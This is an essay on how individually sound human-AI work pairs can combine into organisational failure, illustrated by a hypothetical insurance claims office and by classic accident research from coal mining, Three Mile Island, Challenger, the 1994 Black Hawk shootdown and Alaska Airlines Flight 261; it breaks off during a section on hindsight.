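# How safe human-AI teams can add up to an organisation that fails

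## The question, and the first theories of accidents without a broken part

An organisation can fail even when everyone in it does acceptable work. Researchers who study industrial accidents have examined this possibility since the mid-twentieth century, first in coal mines and later in control rooms, nuclear reactors and missile forces. The same question now arises in ordinary offices, where employees do part of their work with an AI system. The obvious way to find out whether this is safe is to check one employee and one system at a time.

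In a hypothetical insurer's claims office, forty handlers each have an AI assistant that reads the file, summarises it and proposes a payment or a refusal. The handler reviews the proposal, changes it where necessary and signs. Every month a quality team samples each handler's files and counts the wrong decisions, late decisions and missed compliance steps. All forty handlers pass every month, with no more than two wrong decisions in a hundred.

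The office can still fail badly. All forty assistants run on the same model, which may misread one clause in an old household policy and propose refusing water damage that the policy covers. The clause turns up in one file out of a hundred, so each handler's score stays within the limit, and the quality team treats the occasional mistake as ordinary error. Yet nearly every customer with that policy and that damage gets a refusal. An appeal to a second handler will probably fail too, because the second handler's assistant misreads the clause in the same way.

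The trouble can also lie in the handoff between groups. Suppose some handlers take claims in and others decide them. The intake staff pass on a doubtful repair invoice because they expect the second group to check it. The second group assumes that anything from intake is genuine. Both groups complete their own checklists, but nobody examines the invoice.

Higher volume can also make an organisation fail when each team works well. Forty pairs of a handler and an assistant, each deciding fifteen claims a day, decide 600 in total. The largest tenth go to three senior reviewers, who can each check twenty properly, so they can just keep up with the 60 they receive. Then a better assistant lets each handler decide thirty claims a day with no loss of accuracy. The reviewers now receive 120 claims a day but can still check only 60 properly. They can let a queue build up, or they can read faster and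 catch fewer errors, and neither choice will change any handler's score.

A *human-AI pair* is one person and the AI system they work with on a task; the office has forty. A pair is *locally safe* when it meets the employer's error, speed and compliance standards for a single pair. An *organisational failure* is serious harm, or loss of function, that the organisation as a whole produces and that nobody can trace to one pair's poor work. The backlog of large claims is an *emergent property* of the office, a property of a whole that depends on how its parts interact and that nobody can find by examining the parts one by one. Anyone who knows how many reviewers there are can easily work out the backlog, but the forty pairs' scores alone are not enough.

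Many disasters in organisations full of competent people are not of this kind, and three questions help to sort them. Were the pairs sound by their own measures? Did the harm come from how their work combined? Would better pairs alone have prevented it? If each handler gets two decisions in a hundred wrong, at random, the office wrongs two customers in a hundred. This harm is the sum of individual errors, and better handlers would prevent it. For the invoice and the backlog, the answers are yes, yes and no. The misread clause is harder to place because a better model would have read it correctly, but the next misreading would still reach every desk at once.

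The last of those questions is hard to answer, because after the event one can nearly always write a rule that would have prevented it (for example, that handlers should have telephoned the repair firm about every invoice). A fair test is what a pair could have done with the information and time it had. The older cases contain no AI, but the same questions apply to a work gang and its machinery, or to an operator and an automatic controller.

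### Coal mining after mechanisation

In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was getting better machinery, but productivity was not rising in step. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%, according to Trist (1981), *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there for industrial fieldwork, published an article in 1951 on how mechanisation had affected the miners' working groups.

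Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team dug out a short stretch of coal and did every task itself. The mechanised longwall method replaced this with one very long face and spread the men along it and over three shifts. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast's guide to the article, no team or person could see the whole task any more, and managers could no longer observe the whole operation, so the mines added intermediate layers of supervision. Efficiency rose, but so did resistance, infighting and blame. The old teams had coordinated the work without anyone having to organise it, because men who left a mess would have to deal with it themselves an hour later.

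Trist and Bamforth had also seen an alternative in the Haighmoor, a South Yorkshire seam where groups of miners used newer equipment but had gone back to sharing tasks and shifts. The article leaves this alternative out. Trist wrote that the regional coal board refused to let the research continue and balked at any mention of it, fearing it would raise expectations the board could not meet.

The Tavistock's later research added figures. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would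 hamper the pullers, who moved the conveyor forward on the next shift. The pullers left old supports lying in the path of the cuttermen. On the other face, which the researchers called composite, 41 men shared one pay packet and rotated through the jobs.

The men on the conventional face spent 32% of their time on activities outside the production cycle, such as waiting or clearing up, and 25 of those 32 percentage points were extra work that one group had made for another. At the end of the filling shift, the cycle was behind schedule 69% of the time, compared with 5% on the composite face. With full allowance for its poorer haulage, the conventional face reached 78% of its estimated potential, while the composite face reached 95%. The conventional face also had about twice the rate of absence through accidents. Its first-line supervisors spent their days bargaining over a price list of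 170 items, compared with seven on the composite face.

The fourteen groups were doing well enough by the measures on their pay slips, and faster cuttermen would not have helped the fillers. The loss arose where one group's work met another's, and the people in charge did not see it. The colliery manager and his deputy had recommended this seam to the researchers as "very normal and well established", and Trist and colleagues found that managers had over the years come to take its output as the natural level. The researchers concede that they compared only one face of each kind, and that some conventional faces elsewhere did better than this one. They claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. But both faces used the same machinery, so machinery cannot explain the gap between them.

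### What automation leaves to people

The next part of the theory concerned a single operator working with a single automatic controller. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) asked what is left for a person to do in a chemical plant or a cockpit once engineers have automated all they can. She answered that the operator is left with the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

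An experienced operator who changes the setting of a process makes few moves and brings it smoothly to the new level, while a novice overshoots and the output swings about the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has only been watching may have become a novice again. Yet he will have to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling. He will also have no time in an emergency to get a feel for what the process is doing, whereas Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this.

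Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, yet asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this task impossible, because the operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

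Her paper does not contain the term *automation bias*, which psychologists began using in the 1990s for the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. She did argue that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which is a reason to expect something like this bias. She also cited an experiment in which operators had the opposite habit. They made every decision themselves, checking the computer's advice only added to their load, and the combined performance was worse than without the computer.

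Most of this argument concerns whether a single pair is sound, and it gives reason to be suspicious when a pair's scores come only from quiet periods. But parts of it apply beyond the pair. An operator who cannot cope calls a supervisor, who has had no more practice and may be equally helpless. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A firm can lose those skills over years while every shift's figures stay good. The senior reviewers in the claims office presumably learned their trade by deciding thousands of claims unaided, and their successors will not have done so. Bainbridge also anticipated the problem of the unread invoice. She wrote that people must know which tasks the computer has taken on, or they will have the same trouble as any human team whose members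 are unsure who is responsible for what.

Her remedies include a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, might need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It added a new one from cloud computing, where computing power had become so cheap that developers could bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to the safety profession. It argues that training, procedures, design and automation all aim to limit the variability of human performance, yet few of these measures would work at all if people did not adapt what they do to the situation.

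### Perrow and Three Mile Island

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on the backup pipes closed. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had shut, but that meant only that the valve had been sent the signal to shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators believed from a gauge reading that the circuit held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

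The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on this accident and published it in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. He observed that small things are always failing in any large plant, and asked why only some of these failures stay small. His answer was two properties of the system, one of which is *interactive complexity*. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, summarise it as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between components, which set off sequences that people cannot see or immediately understand. The closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light had no designed connection, and their combined effect looked to the operators like a different fault.

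The other property is *tight coupling*, which means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to stop an error spreading. A reactor core, for example, keeps producing heat after shutdown, so engineers cannot leave it overnight while they decide what to do.

Either property is manageable alone. If a system is complex but loosely coupled, strange combinations turn up and people have time to puzzle them out. If it is tightly coupled but simple, trouble moves fast along a path that the designers foresaw, and a drilled response can meet it. Where both are present, failures combine in a way that no one recognises and spread before anyone has worked it out. Perrow called the result a system accident, or a normal accident, and by "normal" he meant that such accidents belong to the nature of the system, however rare they may be. He set out the four combinations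 in a chart, on which he placed some dozens of industries and institutions, these among them:

| | Simple, linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, mining |

Mining's place on the chart fits the Tavistock's evidence fairly well. When a shift fell behind, the pit lost coal and sent reinforcements, and the cycle continued the next day. So an organisation can fail without tight coupling. Perrow was explaining sudden failures, but in a loosely coupled organisation failure may be a steady loss that people stop noticing.

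Perrow argued that redundancy, the engineer's usual answer to failure, does not solve the problem, because every backup device makes the system more complex and tempts people to run it harder. Reorganising the staff does not help either. Complex interactions call for people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, because there is no time to improvise and a wrong move spreads. An organisation with both complex interactions and tight coupling needs local freedom and central control at once, and Perrow argued that it cannot have both. If an accident there would also be catastrophic, he concluded, society should redesign the technology radically or give it up.

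Three Mile Island is an awkward example of an accident without a broken part, because a valve did break, others were in the wrong position, and an instrument gave a misleading reading. Perrow claimed that faults like these are bound to exist in such a plant and that their combination did the harm, so more competent operators would not have saved it. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed this in 2001, arguing that ordinary management failure explains the accident, above all a failure to pass on information. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio and the operators there had made the same mistake about the water level, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. If Hopkins is right, the accident was foreseeable and so was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. It may still count as an organisational failure, because the operators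 could not have acted on a warning that had not reached them, but it was not one in which every part was sound. Dulac and colleagues remark that Perrow concentrated on failures, and that accidents can also happen when every component works as designed but the interaction between them is unsafe. The claims office is an example of this second type.

They also think him too gloomy. They agree with him about redundancy, and cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But redundancy is among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material, fit an interlock, remove needless complexity, or loosen the coupling between parts. They also don't have to foresee every accident, since a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without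 knowing what will sink the ship.

### The reply from the carriers, and Sagan's test

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, took up Perrow's challenge by studying organisations that ought to have had disasters but had not. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power operations, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices that such research recommends. Several independent channels of communication and decision-making back one another up. The people closest to a danger have the authority to act on it (on a carrier's deck, the most junior sailor can stop flight operations). The organisation trains its people continuously, recruits people who will keep up its culture of safety, and studies near-misses as well as accidents.

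This was a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. The argument was that if everybody has absorbed the same priorities, the centre can let people act on their own and still count on them to act alike. If this is correct, the way work combines can make an organisation safer than its members, as well as more dangerous.

Dulac and colleagues dispute both the evidence and the advice. Roberts had proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They object that it is hard to think of an organisation that would not meet this standard, and that the accident rate of carrier landings is relatively high. They add that safety is an easy priority for air traffic controllers, who exist to provide it, and for a carrier in peacetime, which can cancel flying in bad weather. Most organisations exist to do something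 else. Their staff may pursue production or speed with perfect reliability and compromise safety as they do it, so that "each employee reliably performing their job is not enough". The Tavistock researchers might have made the same complaint about the cuttermen.

In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The limits of safety*. The arsenal suited the test because it was complex and tightly coupled, which favoured Perrow's theory, but had an apparently excellent safety record, which favoured Berkeley's. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found a series of close calls that the record did not show. He concluded that backup systems, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the weapons safe.

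Sagan's chapters on the Cuban missile crisis and on a bomber crash at Thule, in Greenland, illustrate his point. During the crisis, in October 1962, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California fitted nuclear warheads to the test missiles there. Another crew at the base then fired a missile out over the Pacific, following a test schedule set before the crisis began. Each crew did its job, but a Soviet observer who knew of the warheads could have mistaken the launch for an attack. The danger arose because nobody had compared the two sets of orders, and better drill by either crew would not have removed it. Nothing came of it, so this is a near-miss and not a failure, but otherwise it fits all three questions better than Three Mile Island does.

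At Thule the safeguard became a hazard. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near the base's early-warning radar so that its crew could report whether a sudden silence from the radar meant an attack or a breakdown. In January 1968 that bomber, with four hydrogen bombs on board, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had gone off, the backup would have produced the same signal of attack that it was there to rule out. *Limits of safety*, a summary of Sagan's argument, makes the general point that redundant devices in a complex organisation often create hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards together. It adds that the organisation learned so little from such events because its members had parochial interests to protect.

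Sagan's evidence favours Perrow but does not settle the debate. A close call that ended well can support either side, since a Berkeley researcher may say that the safeguards held. And a forecast that a serious accident will happen "over the long run" cannot be proved wrong, because it has no deadline.

A more damaging objection is that nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling. Perrow admitted in his book that he had placed the systems on his chart by his own judgement. Researchers disagree, for example, about air traffic control. The Berkeley group counted tight coupling among the marks of the organisations it studied. Dulac and colleagues, who apply Perrow's definitions to the same system, find it loosely coupled by design, because controllers divide the sky into sectors, restrict what passes between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a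 mistake. The safety of air traffic control supports Perrow's theory if the system is loosely coupled, but refutes it if the system is tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues also hold that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, so the two axes of the chart may not be independent. A system may also look more complex and more tightly coupled after an accident than it did before.

That is a serious fault in a theory meant to predict which industries will have disasters. It matters less to someone arranging the work of a particular office. An insurer may not know where its claims department belongs on Perrow's chart, but it can still see that holding a payment overnight gives someone time to stop it.

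## How sensible local habits drift apart, from Challenger to 2011

Perrow took a plant's complexity and coupling as given and asked what happens when small faults interact inside it. He said less about how the faults got there or why people tolerated them. After 1986, several researchers studied the years before an accident, when work changes a little at a time and each change makes sense to the people who make it. An office can drift this way for years without being complex or tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

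### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had failed in unusual cold and let hot gas burn through a booster's wall. The night before, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had argued against launching in such cold, but NASA's managers went ahead. A presidential commission found that shuttles had been returning with damaged O-rings for years. Its report left the impression that managers had known the danger and broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

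*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger as an apparent case of organisational misconduct and came to give that idea up. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that all three complied. In 1985, for example, NASA had put a "launch constraint" on the boosters after heavy O-ring damage, and a manager had then waived it before every remaining flight that year. The commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded the review and allowed an exception. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts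 for other parts of the shuttle, because the procedure required engineers to judge every risk that remained after they had done what they could.

Diane Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, attributes the accident to conformity. When engineers found eroded O-rings after a flight, they first treated the erosion as a possible danger. They then analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. After the next shuttle came back safely, that amount became the precedent for the following decision, and over the years they accepted more and more erosion. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to count as normal because nothing bad has followed.

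The warnings were also less clear at the time than they look now. In *System Effects*, Vaughan sorts them by how they appeared to the engineers. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by a repair and then several flights without damage. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too odd to recur. Frequent damage became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty that engineers added as an extra sealant, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

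Nobody stopped to settle the matter because of production pressure. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget, and the agency justified its funding by flying often. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on joints, because an eroded O-ring cost nothing, while a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea.

NASA also had a four-tier review before each launch and several safety bodies, none of which intervened. Vaughan's explanation is *structural secrecy*, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the material had shrunk to two pages, covered in ten minutes, and the doubts no longer appeared. An external safety panel was independent, but it inspected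 rarely and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers had already labelled serious.

The harm came only partly from how sound pieces of work combined. Everyone followed the rules, but the project group had misjudged one faulty part, and a better analysis by that group might have grounded the shuttle. The organisation contributed because its four tiers of review provided little more protection than one, since each tier relied on the analysis made at the bottom. The best evidence that this was a property of the organisation came seventeen years later, when new people repeated the pattern. NASA had moved or retired the managers responsible, rewritten procedures and brought astronauts into the launch decision. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, to a foam strike of a kind that had been happening for years. A few days afterwards the programme manager said of the foam, "We were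 comfortable with it."

Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had opposed the launch most strongly, disliked Vaughan's account. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, since a cultural explanation has to allow for the people who shared the culture and still opposed the launch.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Vaughan explained one agency, but the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen wanted a model for any organisation that handles a hazard. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures everyday work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, and the workload is more than people will bear if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, past which someone gets hurt.

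People vary how they work all the time, and Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But two steady pressures push work towards the boundary of safe performance. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the organisation away from bankruptcy, and workers look for the easiest way to do a job, which moves them away from overload. A safety campaign pushes back only while someone keeps it up.

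Telling everyone to follow the rules does little to solve the problem, because a rule usually covers one task in isolation, while the worker has several tasks in hand and faces conditions the rule's writer did not foresee. Rasmussen notes that civil servants can go on strike by working exactly to rule. Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, which managers and procedures describe, from *work as done*, which people actually perform. Some gap between the two is normal, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule by following established practice.

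Hazardous plants usually have several layers of protection, and Rasmussen saw a danger in this arrangement. If a worker lets one layer lapse, the others still hold, so the worker gets no sign that anything is wrong. Workers elsewhere may be letting their own layers lapse for equally good reasons. How far one person can safely depart from the rules therefore depends on what people in other departments have done, which that person cannot see.

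His illustration is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen's diagram of the accident traces it back through separate offices:

- A shipyard had added equipment, which made the ship heavier. Lorry companies made a habit of carrying excess loads, and the passenger office let too many people aboard. All of this reduced the ship's stability.
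- Traffic planners had moved the ship from the Calais route to Zeebrugge. The berth there was different, so the crew had to change the way they docked.
- Operations managers had issued standing orders and were pressing for quick departures, which shaped the captain's planning and the crew's habits.

Each office was saving money or time in its own work. Nobody in the company saw the whole tree on an ordinary working day, though an analyst can draw it afterwards.

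The case is less clear-cut than the diagram suggests. The official inquiry found that the seaman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin, and that managers had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. This capsizing would have been prevented if the seaman had been awake or the company had installed a cheap warning light. Rasmussen argues that if some extra measure had removed this cause, another would very likely have set off the accident at another time. That may be true of a ship run this way, but nobody can check it.

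Rasmussen was sceptical of improving safety one part at a time. His group had often found that when designers made one part safer, people adapted in ways that cancelled the gain. For instance, people tend to use up a wider safety margin. He recommended showing workers where the boundary lies and letting them practise near it, and thought that working close to a known limit might be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unnoticed.

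### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. An AWACS radar aircraft was directing both flights. Two years of inquiries identified over 130 mistakes but no single cause. Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had himself been a victim of friendly fire. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the shootdown to *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

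Snook divides the life of an organisation into four states, according to whether people act on common rules or on the needs of their own task, and whether events make the units depend closely on one another. *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, describes how a workplace passes through the early states. In the *designed* state, planners write strict rules for the worst case, in which everyone depends on everyone else. In the *engineered* state, work has begun and the units turn out to depend on one another only loosely, but staff still obey the rules, at first to avoid punishment. With experience they start to depart from the rules to get the job done, and when that becomes common the organisation is in the *applied* state. It enters the *failed* state when events suddenly make the units depend closely on one another again, and each acts on its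 own local practice while expecting the others to follow the rules.

The safety rules in northern Iraq were carefully designed. After the Gulf War, a coalition had closed the airspace to Iraqi aircraft so that relief workers could help Kurdish refugees. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, written orders required fighters to sweep the zone before any allied aircraft entered. Aircraft inside it had to use a particular radio frequency and transmit an identification code for the zone. AWACS controllers were to track everyone, and pilots needed approval from a command officer aboard the AWACS before firing. The commanders had deliberately made these rules of engagement slow because so many nations were flying there. The day after the shootdown, a general still described the operation as it had been designed. According to the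 Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*, he told reporters that the crews should have been "tied in tightly" at a meeting the day before, and that it was safe to assume the meeting had taken place.

Meanwhile the units had adapted. Leveson and colleagues describe a whole series of local arrangements, most of which had a sensible reason:

- Army helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they had received an official exemption from waiting for the sweep. Nobody told the F-15 pilots.
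- The helicopters stayed on the outside frequency because they lacked the fighters' new anti-jamming radios. The commander had approved this as a safety measure. The fighters' orders listed the aircraft for which pilots should switch the anti-jamming mode off, but the list omitted Black Hawks.
- Helicopter pilots did not know that the zone had its own identification code.
- On the AWACS, the controller for aircraft on their way to the zone was supposed to hand them over to a second controller once they were inside. Crews had stopped doing this for helicopters, which usually stayed near the border, so that two handovers for a brief visit seemed a waste of effort.
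- The leader of an F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to obtain the helicopters' schedules, because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15s never did, and their leader had not asked.

Coordination between the Army and Air Force had also weakened. The coalition had abolished the post responsible for coordinating their flights, and nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. The overall commander thought coordination was fine. He flew with the F-16s, whose briefings did include the helicopters, and he often rode in the Black Hawks, where the AWACS seemed to be tracking the flight.

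On 14 April the units had to coordinate after all. The Black Hawks entered the zone, landed at Zakhu, then took off for a city deep inside it. They gave the city's code name, which the controller did not recognise or look up, and he still believed they were near the border. As they flew into the mountains, their radar returns faded and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens. Earlier, a surveillance officer had put an arrow on a senior colleague's screen to ask about the stray symbol, but the colleague did not respond and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

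The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters had entered, expecting to be the first aircraft in the zone. Two minutes later the lead pilot picked up a low, slow contact. He queried its code and got the wrong answer. He tried a second identification system, which showed a friendly signal for only about a second. Nobody has fully explained why. He reported the contact, and the AWACS controller replied that there was none there. When the pilot reported it again, the controller saw returns at that spot but did not say that they might be friendly. The helicopter crews were on another frequency and could not hear any of this.

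The lead pilot flew past to look. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them resemble the Russian-built Hinds that Iraq flew. The Army had supplied his training pictures, all taken from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with those tanks. He identified the helicopters as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement, and both pilots fired.

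Of the classic cases, this one comes closest to an organisation failing because of how its parts fit together. It is still an imperfect example, because the fighter pilots did not do acceptable work. As Leveson and colleagues point out, the lead pilot made no second pass and did not ask the command officer for the approval that the rules required. The wingman had not identified anything and did not say so. They were not short of time, since a Hind poses little threat to an F-15. More careful pilots would probably have prevented the 26 deaths.

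But a more careful crew would not have removed the danger. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and had asked for radios to talk to the fighters. They got the radios after the shootdown. Snook blamed the missing handover on a broken terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat together. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers routinely skipped the handover for helicopters even when sitting side by side. Their correction supports Snook's theory, because it means the practice had drifted before the terminal broke.

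### Dekker and the jackscrew

Sidney Dekker, a specialist in aviation safety, made drift into a general theory of how very safe industries fail. His main example, in an essay that preceded his 2011 book *Drift into Failure*, is Alaska Airlines Flight 261. The plane, an MD-83 airliner, crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A nut travelling up and down a long screw, the jackscrew, set the angle of the plane's horizontal tail. If the thread of the nut wears away, the pilots lose control of the plane's pitch. Grease slows the wear, which mechanics measure by checking the play between nut and screw.

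The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, traces how both maintenance intervals grew:

| | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
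| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Committees of airlines, manufacturers and regulators shaped the maintenance standards. Some changes were by-products of rescheduling. When the airline lengthened the interval between routine inspections, every task attached to them was also done less often. Dekker stresses that each extension was a small step from the last norm and that the regulator agreed to it. Anyone can measure how much money an early arrival or a skipped maintenance stop saves, but nobody can see how much it reduces safety.

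A long greasing interval may also be tolerable if somebody measures the wear often, and rare measurements may be tolerable if the screw always has grease. The airline lengthened both intervals. One missed greasing leaves the screw without fresh grease for about 600 hours if the interval is 300 hours, but for about 5,100 if it is 2,550. According to the account of the accident in *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the longer greasing interval made it more likely that one poor greasing would lead to excessive wear, and the longer checking interval let that wear continue to the point of failure.

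Dekker writes of the extended checks that "no rules were violated", which is true of the schedule but not of the work. The NTSB, the official investigator, attributed the excessive wear to insufficient lubrication by the airline and listed the longer intervals as a contributing factor. According to *Alaska Airlines Flight 261*, a later analysis of the accident, investigators also found unapproved tools and measuring methods. The mechanics' work was unsound, and properly applied grease would probably have prevented this crash.

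Dekker replies that the poor work had itself become ordinary. Mechanics greased the screw at night from the basket of a lift truck, sometimes in the rain, reaching through two small panels barely big enough for a hand. The mechanic who did the last greasing had taken to wearing a head lamp. The airline had only one fixture for the wear check, which it had made itself and which did not meet the manufacturer's specification. Nobody reported any of this as an incident because it happened every time. Nobody had to record the measurements either, so no one could have noticed a trend. Before 1985, failing to check the wear at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident at Alaska Airlines, but by 1996 the schedule allowed nearly four times as long. Dekker concludes that in very safe systems accidents follow from normal work, without serious incidents beforehand.

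The 2011 book generalises this into five features of drift. Scarce resources and competition push an organisation to economise, which it does in small steps. Starting conditions matter a great deal, the technology behaves in ways its makers did not foresee, and the bodies meant to protect the system help move it towards danger. Slides from Aalto University (2023) summarise the book's message as "the enemy of safety is complexity, not human error". Dekker (2012), in *Drifting into Failure*, extends the argument to finance, where a formula for pricing bundles of debt was "a beautiful thing—in isolation". However, applying the theory this widely makes it harder to name an organisation that it does not describe.

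### What a run of successes proves

All these accounts depend on people taking past success as evidence of safety. Simple arithmetic shows that a clean record is weak evidence.

Suppose that skipping a certain check causes harm once in 500 times, at random. Someone who skips it 200 times has about a 67% chance, or (499/500)^200, of seeing nothing go wrong. If they began by thinking it equally likely that skipping was harmless or that it carried this risk, 200 skips without harm should lower the probability they give to the risk only from 50% to about 40%.

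The same calculation can be reversed to give an upper limit on the risk. Let p be the chance of harm on each run, so the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. By a common convention, the limit is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 clean runs, the risk could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, more than seven times the true figure in the example. It takes 1,500 clean runs to bring the limit down to one in 500.

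Before the *Challenger* disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of about one in eight per flight. It was even weaker evidence about *Challenger*'s final launch, because none of the earlier flights had taken off in such cold.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same from one run to the next, but drift changes it. Years of safe flying with greasing every 1,000 hours are weak evidence that greasing every 2,550 hours is safe. The count of successes should restart from zero every time an organisation relaxes its practice, but people keep counting the old ones. The rule also works badly for harm that builds up unseen, such as wear on a screw thread.

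A large organisation can learn less from its experience than its size would suggest. If each of forty claims handlers skips the check 200 times, the office has skipped it 8,000 times and caused harm in about 16 cases. Yet about 27 of the forty will never have had a bad case, and can honestly tell a new colleague that the check is a waste of time. The harm is the sum of individual errors and is not emergent, but the failure to learn from it belongs to the office, because the evidence exists only when somebody combines the forty records.

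### Whether anyone can see drift coming

Critics of drift theory object that drift is easy to find once the outcome is known. Vaughan herself showed how such hindsight distorted the presidential commission's inquiry into Challenger. The commission had three months. Its investigators looked for witnesses who could explain the bad decision, and of the fifteen working engineers on the teleconference they called only the seven who had opposed the launch. The commissioners examined the charts for the boosters but not for other parts, so the phrase "acceptable risk" looked like recklessness specific to the boosters.

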